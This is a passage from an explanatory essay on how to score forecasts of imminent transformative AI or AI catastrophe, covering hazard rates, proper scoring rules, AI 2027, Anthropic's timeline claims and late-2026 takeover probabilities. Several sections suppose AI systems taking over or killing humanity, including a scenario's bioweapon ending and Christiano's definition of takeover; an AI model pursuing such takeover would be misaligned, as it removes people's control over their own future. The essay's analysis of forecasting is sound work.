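# How to score forecasters who repeatedly predict imminent transformative AI or AI catastrophe

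## The dispute and the basic ideas needed to judge it

For years, some researchers and writers have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon transform the world or cause a catastrophe. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AI catastrophe is a very large disaster caused by AI, up to human extinction. Neither has happened yet. A forecaster who said "soon" ten years ago may have been wrong or only early, and one who said "not soon" may have been right or only lucky so far. Scoring these forecasts means assigning them numbers by a rule that treats both kinds of forecaster alike.

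### The accusation and the reply

The usual complaint is that people who warn about AI cry wolf. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, made it while moderating DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), a panel of AI experts. He said that safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem" and that people are starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

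The complaint grew louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023, all from people more senior than Coxon. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that the industry has been calling unimaginable risks imminent for years and that "None of that has come to pass". But the dated failures he lists are about spam and Mars, not AI catastrophe. Bill Gates promised in 2004 to end spam within two years, and Elon Musk promised to put a man on Mars within ten years.

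The reply rests mainly on that gap. In a January 2025 essay, *Are AI safetyists crying wolf?*, a newsletter writer who publishes as Sarah asked where the falsified predictions were. The critics she had read cited none. Some cited calls for regulation, such as the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training, but those named no date for a disaster. She then asked on Twitter for examples and received none that met her bar, which she admitted was high. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with her, so the result is only modest evidence that such forecasts are rare. She also defended Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whose 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years does not expire until 2043.

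Critics have stronger evidence against forecasts of AI's arrival than against forecasts of catastrophe. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 statement that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 statement that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Neither prediction came true by its deadline. However, both were boasts about progress rather than warnings, and the catalogue has no category for catastrophe.

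Still, a record with no missed dates may be worth very little, because the forecaster may never have named one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill every human. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this theory makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". This objection is nearly the opposite of Roose's charge. A single forecast cannot both have failed and be untestable, but a movement can easily include some people whose forecasts failed and others who never made a testable one.

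A few writers have tried to commit themselves in advance. Sarah conceded that if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that her side cried wolf. In the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people on the forum seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like 2025, but admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like". Without what forecasters call resolution criteria, a written test that decides whether the event has happened, both sides can claim that 2028 supports them.

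### Why a tally of hits and misses does not fit

A daily rain forecast turns out right or wrong within a day, so a year of them gives 365 results to count. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe concern one event, which might come in any year or never. It is therefore a mistake to count four warnings since 2023 as four failed trials, because they all concern the same question, which is still open.

Most of the statements are also probabilities. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reprints one to reject it. It comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a broader forecast from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He sees "maybe 20%" that within a year AI misalignment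 stops people going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. If life is normal in November 2027, a tally of hits and misses would count his forecast as a miss, even though he gave that outcome about 80%.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions makes this error with the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The archive marks his prediction "falsified", the same verdict it gives Simon's unqualified "will", although Good's wording allowed up to a 50% chance that no one would build such a machine by then.

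The forecasting record is also incomplete because the predicted event has not happened, so its date, if it has one, is unknown. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, and one forecaster knows this and warns of it every January. Her warnings will appear to fail in about nine years out of ten. A colleague who predicts every January that nothing will happen will have a perfect record until the year of the disaster, and if the disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to correct it. Statisticians call a record that stops before the event right-censored, meaning that it shows only that the event had not happened by a certain date.

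### A forecast as a spread over dates

The first step in fixing this is to write down the full forecast. A time-to-event forecast is a probability distribution over when the event will happen, including the chance that it never does. Here is an invented forecaster's distribution at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that the event happens in this year | Survival probability at the year's end | Hazard rate for the year |
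|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 90% | 10/100 = 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 70% | 20/90 = 22% |
| 2029 | 15% | 55% | 15/70 = 21% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% | 10/55 = 18% |
| 2031 | 10% | 35% | 10/45 = 22% |
| 2032 or later | 25% | | |
| Never | 10% | | |

The modal date is the single most likely date, here 2028. The median date is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It falls in 2030, since the yearly chances add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. A journalist could honestly report that this forecaster "predicts 2028" or that she "predicts 2030", but either report would omit that she sees a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2028. A forecaster who puts more than half of the probability on "never" has no median date but can still have a modal date.

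The survival probability is the probability that the event has not happened by a given date. It starts at 100% and falls each year by the probability assigned to that year. The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For a given year, it equals the probability assigned to that year divided by the survival probability at the end of the previous year. The survival probability is also the product of one minus each year's hazard rate, so at the end of 2029 it is 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55.

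The years 2027 and 2031 have the same 10% in the second column but very different hazard rates. By the start of 2031, four quiet years (years in which the forecast event does not happen) have eliminated 55 points of the forecaster's probability, so the 10 points for 2031 are now 10 out of the remaining 45. If she sticks to her original forecast and learns nothing else, she will say at the start of each year from 2028 to 2031 that the chance for the coming year is around one in five. These statements all follow from a single unchanged forecast, even though to an onlooker she sounds like someone who keeps pushing back her prediction. Their consistency does not show whether the original forecast was credible.

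Hazard rates also make loosely worded forecasts comparable. Hubinger's 10% over the decade would be a hazard of about 1% a year if spread evenly. Shlegeris's figure is 20% for one year, but it covers a much broader set of outcomes than extinction.

### How to score a probability

One test of a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, about one in ten of the events that someone gives a 10% chance should happen. Checking calibration takes many settled forecasts, and a question about human extinction can supply at most one. Even perfect calibration doesn't always require skill, since anyone can achieve it with a fair die by always giving each face a probability of one-sixth.

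Scoring rules, by contrast, apply to each forecast separately. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and it is *proper* if forecasters get their best score, on average, by reporting what they actually believe. Two proper rules are in common use:

- Log score = ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. Higher is better. The best possible score is 0, and there is no worst.
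- Brier score = (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability given to the event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and the range is 0 to 1.

Simpler rules look adequate until someone tries to do well by them. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the guide to scoring on a large forecasting website, has a good example. Let the naive score be just the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome, and let the question be whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says one-sixth, about 17%. The average scores, worked out for three possible answers, are these:

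| Stated chance of a six | Naive score (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

Under the naive score, a forecast of 5% does better than the true probability, and 0% would do better still, with a score of 0.83. The true probability gets the best score under both the log and Brier rules.

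The die example generalizes. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is *q* and states *r*, the expected naive score is *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). This is a straight line in *r* with slope 2*q* − 1, so the best answer is 0% when *q* is below one half and 100% when it is above. The expected log score is *q* ln(*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope, *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), is positive when *r* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *q*, so the score has a single peak at the honest answer. The expected Brier score is (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *r* equals *q*.

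This matters to the cry-wolf dispute because a tally of hits and misses has the same fault as the naive score. Someone who privately believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe gets the best expected tally by predicting that it won't happen.

The two proper rules treat extreme forecasts differently. As Metaculus points out, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 on the log score if the event happens, but loses 2.3 if it does not (−6.9 instead of −4.6). On the Brier score, the two forecasts are almost indistinguishable if the event does not happen, at 0.98 and 0.998. Both rules are symmetrical, so on the log score a sceptic who gives transformative AI a 0.1% chance by some date, and sees it arrive, gets the same −6.9 as an enthusiast who gives it 99.9% and sees the date pass without it.

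Good and Simon get very different scores under these formulas. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, Good's log score is −0.80 and his Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the −0.69 and 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. If we generously read Simon's "will" as 99%, his scores are −4.6 and 0.98.

When a forecast spreads probability over dates, the log score uses the probability density at the date the event happens. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so we must either wait to compute this form of the score or adapt it.

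A proper scoring rule only gives forecasters an incentive to state their real beliefs. It doesn't ensure that those beliefs are well founded, so it would not resolve Ball's objection that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". A single score is also weak evidence of skill, because a bad forecaster can be lucky once. Metaculus advises looking only at totals over many questions.

### Three questions that get run together

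Roose's remark goes from the fact that released systems have not ended the world to discounting the people who warn about them. That step involves at least three questions: whether the predicted event is likely soon, whether the forecaster is reliable, and whether the warning was worth giving.

An example from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), separates them well. A patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. She repeats the warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The safe doses gave him some evidence about the drug at those doses, but little about a dose twice as large as any he had tried. They were also weak evidence about the doctor, who had never said that harm was likely. And he would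 have given up little by heeding her warnings, whatever the odds. Alexander wrote the story so that the drug kills, but a doctor who warned about a harmless drug would have seen the same three safe doses. It is harder to say how many safe doses she should see before she stops warning.

The first question is about the world, and a forecaster's record is only one piece of evidence on it, along with what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. A forecaster's reliability depends on how their forecasts have fared across many settled questions, and recent evidence on this does not favor cautious forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the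 most, while AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is some evidence against Ball's view that working in the industry makes people less reliable. However, the comparison covers only how fast AI's abilities improved over 18 months, and someone who forecast that correctly could still be wrong about extinction.

Whether a warning was worth giving depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed threat would do, as well as on how likely the threat was. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, applies this to the fable. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth accepting to stop one attack. A villager can accept this reasoning and still think a wolf is very unlikely to come tonight. Marcus holds roughly this position on AI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he dismisses timelines of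 two to three years for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), but he still wants society to work much harder on AI safety because he thinks even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time.

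## What a forecaster is committed to by saying "soon"

People on both sides of this dispute count many different statements as predictions that transformative AI or a catastrophe is coming soon. Some give a date and a probability, while others commit the speaker to almost nothing. Here are six kinds, with invented examples that all mention 2030.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the speaker has claimed | Score if 2030 ends without the event |
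|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline with a probability | "There is a 30% chance by the end of 2030" | A chance of 30% | Log −0.36, Brier 0.09 |
| Deadline without a probability | "It will be here by the end of 2030" | A chance above 50%, probably far above | A miss, with no number until someone supplies a probability |
| Median | "My median is the end of 2030" | A chance of 50% | Log −0.69, Brier 0.25 |
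| Modal scenario | "2030 is the likeliest year" | That no other year is likelier | None without the probability for each year |
| Warning | "It could come by 2030" | A chance above zero | None |
| Policy proposal | "Companies should pause until 2030" | That a pause is worth its cost | None |

When a forecaster's median date passes without the event, the failure is mild. The forecaster gave 50% to each outcome, so the log score is −0.69 whether or not the event came in time. An unqualified "will" is harder to score, because the scorer has to guess the probability behind it. If the guess is 80%, a miss scores −1.6, much better than the −4.6 that Simon's "will" received at 99%.

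A forecaster who spreads probability over several decades might give the modal (most likely) year only 6%, and would then expect the event not to happen that year. A warning that something could happen is almost impossible to get wrong, so it should get no credit if the event does happen.

A policy proposal can make sense even if the danger it addresses is unlikely. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. This is advice, so it should be judged by its costs and benefits. But proposals often contain forecasts. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano also thinks that fixing the companies' security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve.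 We can check that forecast if the companies try.

The same sorting applies to sceptics' claims. "AI will not transform the world by 2030" gives a deadline but no probability, and someone who says "I doubt it will happen by 2030" could still think there is a 45% chance that it will.

### Scenario years and medians in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a small forecasting group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. In the ending the group thought more likely of the two it wrote, AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon in 2030.

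When AI 2027 was published, its authors' own forecasts were later than the title suggests. They wrote that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while they worked on the story. Another author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both therefore put the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%.

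Lifland explained the choice of 2027 in a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The scenario matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and at publication nearly everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a lot of rewriting.

Many newspapers missed this. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which states that the group's members had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Its list of errors includes an Inc headline about an expert predicting the end of humanity in 2027, though even in the story's worse ending that doesn't happen until 2030.

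A subtler mistake was to compare the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Starting from 2027, the scenario's modal year, makes the delay look a year longer. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Naming the scenario after its modal year probably added to the confusion.

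Kokotajlo made firmer commitments elsewhere, and a scorer should use those. In February 2024 he gave a 50% chance of AGI arriving within about three years. If AGI has not arrived by about February 2027, the forecast will count as a miss, but its log score will be −0.69, the same as if AGI had arrived in time.

A scenario also shouldn't be graded line by line, because each added detail makes the whole less likely. Lifland and his coauthors had to give their fictional AI a particular goal, and he recalled that they thought the one they chose was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. They also couldn't just write down the most likely event for each month, because a story made only of best guesses can leave out something that will probably happen. Lifland's example is a world with a 3% chance each month of something very strange. The best guess for any single month is that nothing strange happens, but the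 chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI" and the 90% of code

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It described these systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Anthropic has more information than most forecasters, but it gave a deadline without a probability or a written test for whether the forecast came true.

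Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from late 2025 by an AI safety organisation, supplied one. It starts from the description of powerful AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and infers three things that such systems could do:

- Carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- Do virtually all the remote scientific research work of any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields.
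- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The forecast has clearly failed if AI systems obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027. The tests concern ability, so it doesn't matter whether employers have replaced anyone or whether there are enough chips to replace everyone at once.

The post then had to guess Anthropic's probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but the company's leaders have also used phrases like "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean only 25%. The post settled on about 50% and put its own estimate at around 6%. Its author was not a sceptic about AI in general, and thought that systems at least this capable were more likely than not within ten years. The log scores would be these:

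| Forecast | Probability | Log score if powerful AI arrives in time | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, read as "we expect" | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Anthropic, read as "could" | 25% | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Redwood Research | 6% | −2.81 | −0.06 |

Redwood Research will beat the 50% reading by 0.63 if powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, and lose by 2.12 if it has. The forecast looks less far-fetched than it did in 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That would nearly meet the first test, though perhaps after July.

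Amodei had also made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing nearly all of it within twelve months.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online list compiled in 2026, treats both deadlines as missed because later public estimates put AI's share of code at major companies at around 25–30%. Redwood Research also thought the 90% forecast had not come true by September 2025, but called the situation somewhat complicated. At Anthropic, AI probably wrote most of the code engineers added to the company's software, and an even larger share of single-use scripts.

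So the result depends on whose code one counts, and on whether throwaway scripts count as much as finished products. Amodei specified neither, at least as these two sources report him. On the reading most favourable to him, the figure was well above 25–30%, but apparently still short of 90%. It is harder to call the twelve-month forecast a miss, because "may" is a warning and has no probability to score.

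Even if the forecast had clearly come true, that would have been weaker evidence of imminent transformative AI than it might seem. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20–40% faster when AI already wrote much of their code. A forecast that is easy to check can still be a poor measure of how close transformative AI is.

### Refusing to name a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. *The Problem*, a 2025 text he co-wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives only loose bounds. He and his colleagues can't rule out its arrival within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. If "moderately surprised" means a 20% chance, their log score would be −1.6 if dangerous AI hasn't arrived after two decades, but no one can assign that score until 2045.

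He was less cautious when he was younger. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes his 2001 guess that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The archive unfairly lists 2010 as the deadline, since his range ran until 2020, but no such takeoff had happened by 2020 either.

His central claim is now that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. This claim is conditional, so years without superintelligence are not evidence against it. He should also get no credit for timing if superintelligence arrives next year, since he never predicted that it would.

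### The catastrophe forecasts of late 2026

Between September and November 2026, several well-known safety researchers gave probabilities of catastrophe. To compare them, one has to convert each into a yearly hazard rate. If *P* is the probability over *n* years and the risk is the same every year, the hazard is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Stated probability | Yearly hazard if spread evenly |
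|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI misalignment stops people living normally | 1 year | "Maybe 20%" | 20% |
| Paul Christiano, podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano, lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | "High risk" | No number |

The hazards differ by a factor of about twenty, but they are for different events. Shlegeris's figure covers much more than extinction, so Hubinger could agree with him about the coming year without contradicting himself. Spreading Hubinger's risk evenly is also an assumption, since he may think that most of it falls in the next three years or in the last three years of the period.

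His wording is also ambiguous. As Wennerberg quotes it, Hubinger wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and that he thought "it is >10% within the next decade". Slashdot's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), keeps the "could". Read literally, this is a more than 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim than a more than 10% chance that it does. He almost certainly meant the stronger claim, but someone defending him in 2036 could point to the weaker one.

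Christiano's statements are the hardest to pin down, because he made several in three months. When he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In November he opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Neither statement gives a probability, and only the second gives a deadline.

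Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and people would be as powerless to stop them as an individual is against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in or soon after such a takeover. Takeover is therefore a different event from extinction, and a scorer who puts his figure next to Hubinger's should say so.

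In the same lecture, he told the audience that for most of them, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. This claim gives no date, but it requires AI to be a likelier cause of death than any other single cause, such as heart disease or cancer. It does not require AI to be likelier than all other causes combined.

Days later, when Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano where he would place the risk of a takeover, he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Someone who believed 6% could say the same, although the headline of Constantin's article reported it as "about 10%". If the risk were 10% in each of three years, the total would be 27%, which most people would call a high risk of losing control of the world. His lecture and his podcast answer are therefore consistent, but nobody could have worked out the 10% from the lecture alone.

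He also gave conditional forecasts. If developers proceed at full speed without precautions, he puts the one-year risk at significantly more than 10%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a figure near 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps, which is a hazard of about 21% a year. If the companies do take such steps, three years without a takeover won't test the 50% figure, and a fair scorer would void the forecast. This requires deciding beforehand what counts as a proactive step.

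Press reports are a poor basis for deciding what a forecaster has committed to. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, attributes the "maybe 20 percent" sentence to Christiano, apparently by mistake, since Wennerberg had quoted nearly the same sentence five days earlier as a post by Shlegeris. Anyone who relied on Wilkins's article would attribute to Christiano a probability about twice his own, for a different event. Wilkins also writes that a coin toss may be our best odds "over the next year or so", but the words he quotes from Christiano include no time frame and apply only to building AI as fast as possible.

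### What counts as the event

Even a forecast with an exact date and probability can't be scored unless people agree on what event it predicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may mean by AI timelines. They include the development of a system with a particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of every human. These events could be years apart, and some may never happen.

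Kokotajlo's forecasts show how easily different events can be treated as one. The AI Futures Project plots his past forecasts as a single series of AGI medians, but his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" and his November 2023 figure was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance on a Metaculus question about whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence by 2040. The group notes that this question might resolve before AGI arrives in the stronger sense it uses, although Kokotajlo had something like that sense in mind when he answered. If so, Metaculus will score him on a weaker event than the one he meant to forecast.

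The gap between weak and strong thresholds may matter a great deal by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues forecast two of them:

- A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They think this will probably happen in 2027.
- Top-expert-dominating AI can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

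Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the main evidence for their update concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually argue that getting from automated AI research to superintelligence also depends on things like collecting data in other fields. If he is right, 2027 could end with a superhuman AI researcher but no superintelligence. Enthusiasts would then say that the intelligence explosion had begun on time, while sceptics would say that superintelligence had not arrived, and both would be correct by the threshold they had picked.

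His disagreement with the group may also be smaller than it sounds. He writes that he doesn't think superintelligence in 2027 is likely, but someone who gave it a 40% chance could say the same, and 40% is within the range he disputes. To score him against the group, we would need his probability.

Forecasters and their critics can both change what counts as a correct prediction after the fact. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks this as falsified because the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown. That growth shows that his advice was bad, but not whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, which is what he predicted.

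Conversely, an enthusiast could declare in 2027 that some impressive but limited system is the "powerful AI" Anthropic had forecast. Redwood Research anticipated this and argued that, given Anthropic's own descriptions, it would be pretty misleading if the forecast had meant something much weaker.

Resolution criteria prevent most of these arguments if someone writes them before the outcome is known. They need a threshold, a deadline and a judge with access to the evidence. Finding such a judge is difficult for AI forecasts because a company may automate its own research months before it releases the system that does so. Its employees would then know that the event had happened before any public evidence appeared. The fairest way to handle old forecasts without criteria is to score each plausible reading and publish all the results.

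### Lists of missed deadlines

Keenable's list has 44 missed claims by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025. It includes only claims that had missed their deadlines by August 28, 2026, so its failure rate is 100% however good the forecasters are. We can't tell from the list whether the 44 misses came from 50 dated claims or 5,000, so it doesn't provide the track record that the cry-wolf dispute lacks.

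The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has the same limitation. Its entries are either "closed (falsified)" or "open", so it has no category for a forecast that came true.

Counting statements instead of people also gives a lot of weight to a few forecasters who make many predictions. Elon Musk accounts for six of the 44 statements and Yudkowsky for three, one of which is about nanotechnology. Keenable defends counting statements by saying that each had its own wording or deadline, but admits that some overlap with or revise earlier ones.

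Many entries on Keenable's list are weaker than flat predictions, including a "might" from Sam Altman, a "near future" from Andrew Ng and some corporate goals. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave an explicit probability distribution, but Keenable grades him on the early tail, which he had called plausible. A forecast that something is plausible isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen. To its credit, Keenable discloses all of this and rates its confidence in each entry.

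Only two of the 44 misses were too pessimistic about AI: Rodney Brooks's claim that the deep-learning era would end by 2020, and Hubert Dreyfus's view of computer chess in the 1960s. This is some evidence that people who set deadlines for AI tend to be too optimistic. However, the rules make it hard for a sceptic's claim to qualify. Someone who says machines will never do something has set no deadline, so the claim may stay off the list even after a machine does it.

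Most of the predictions on the lists are also about something other than disaster. Keenable's recent misses are mostly about self-driving cars, AGI, coding, AI agents and jobs. Among the archive's older entries, the closest to a dated prediction of catastrophe is by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993 he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The thirty years ended in 2023, so the first half of his forecast failed. The second half had no date of its own, and Vinge did not say in that sentence whether the end of the human era meant that everyone would die.

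## How much a year without the event should change our minds

A year without the event is evidence against any forecaster who thought it likely to happen that year. The strength of the evidence depends on the probabilities that the forecaster and a rival each gave the event.

The simplest case is a constant hazard rate, *h*, meaning that the event has the same probability each year if it hasn't already happened. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Here are the results for ten years, compared with those for a sceptic who puts *h* at 2%.

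| Yearly hazard | Chance of ten quiet years | Likelihood ratio in favour of the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 29 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability the sceptic gave to ten quiet years, 0.82, divided by the probability the other forecaster gave. If the other forecaster said 10% a year, the ratio is 2.3, which is weak evidence. A coin landing heads once favours its being two-headed over its being fair by a ratio of 2, and few people would conclude from one toss that the coin was two-headed. Someone who began with no preference between the 2% and 10% forecasters should be 70% confident in the sceptic after ten quiet years. If the other forecaster had said 30%, that confidence should be 97%.

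High confidence therefore lowers a forecaster's score much more than repetition does. A forecaster who says 10% a year would need about 40 years without the event to fall as far behind the sceptic as one who says 30% falls in ten. How often someone states a forecast makes no difference. Saying "30% this year" every January for a decade implies a 97% chance that the event happens in that decade. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses as much as someone who said "97% within ten years" once.

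One year without the event would be only weak evidence against the forecasts of late 2026. A quiet year would favour a sceptic's 1% for an AI takeover within the year over Christiano's rough 10% for the same event by a ratio of only 1.1. For Shlegeris's 20%, which covers a broader event, the ratio against a sceptic's 1% would be 1.24. If he and the sceptic repeated those forecasts through ten quiet years, the ratio would grow to 8.4, which would be hard to dismiss. Quiet years would count much less against Hubinger's forecast. If he meant exactly 10% over the decade, ten of them would favour even a forecast that extinction was impossible by a ratio of just 1.1.

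### Overlapping forecasts

Suppose that at the start of every year from 2015 to 2024, someone says there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years. By the end of 2024, six of her ten forecasts have expired, the first covering 2015–2019 and the sixth covering 2020–2024. A critic might treat these as six independent coin tosses and conclude that, if her 50% figure was right, the chance of transformative AI not arriving in any of the six periods was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

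But the six windows cover only ten different years. A 50% chance over five years, spread evenly, is a hazard of 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 13% a year. If her forecasts are right, the chance of ten years without the event is 0.87¹⁰, or about 1/4.

Going through the windows in order gives the same result. The first has a 1/2 chance of being quiet. If it is, the second window adds only one new year, 2020, because its other four years were already quiet. That year has an 87% chance of being quiet too, as does each new year up to 2024. The chance that all the windows are quiet is therefore 0.5 × 0.87⁵, or about 1/4, which is 16 times the critic's figure.

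If she had made the same forecast at the start of every month, 61 windows would have closed by the end of 2024. The coin-toss method would then put the chance at 1 in 2 billion billion, even though she had said nothing new about the world. The correct answer would still be 1/4. A fair critic should count the years without the event that her forecasts covered, rather than the number of forecasts.

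This calculation assumes she spreads her 50% evenly over the five years. If she always puts it all on the fifth year, a different problem arises, explained at the end of this section.

### "Always seven years away"

If the yearly hazard *h* is constant, the median date stays the same number of years away. The median wait *m* satisfies (1 − *h*)ᵐ = 0.5, so *m* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*). A seven-year median requires a hazard of about 9.4% a year. After a year without the event, the hazard is still 9.4%, so the median is still seven years away, as it would be after fifty more such years.

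Mathematicians call a process memoryless if the chance of the event in the next year stays the same however long we have already waited. The standard example, which *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) also uses, is a radioactive atom. If it has a half-life of seven years and has not decayed after a century, its chance of decaying within the next seven years is still 50%. A physicist who said so each year would be right every time. Similarly, forecasts that put AI 15 to 25 years away decade after decade need not contradict one another, because a constant chance of about 3.4% a year always puts the median 20 years ahead.

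A forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong. If the yearly hazard is 9.4%, the chance of twenty years without the event is only 14%, compared with 67% under the sceptic's 2%, so twenty such years favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of 4.8. Physicists don't need to revise an atom's hazard when it survives a long time, because they know its half-life from observing huge numbers of identical atoms. Nobody has watched thousands of civilisations develop AI, so a forecaster who never revises the hazard is claiming to know it better than anyone could.

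### Rising and falling hazards

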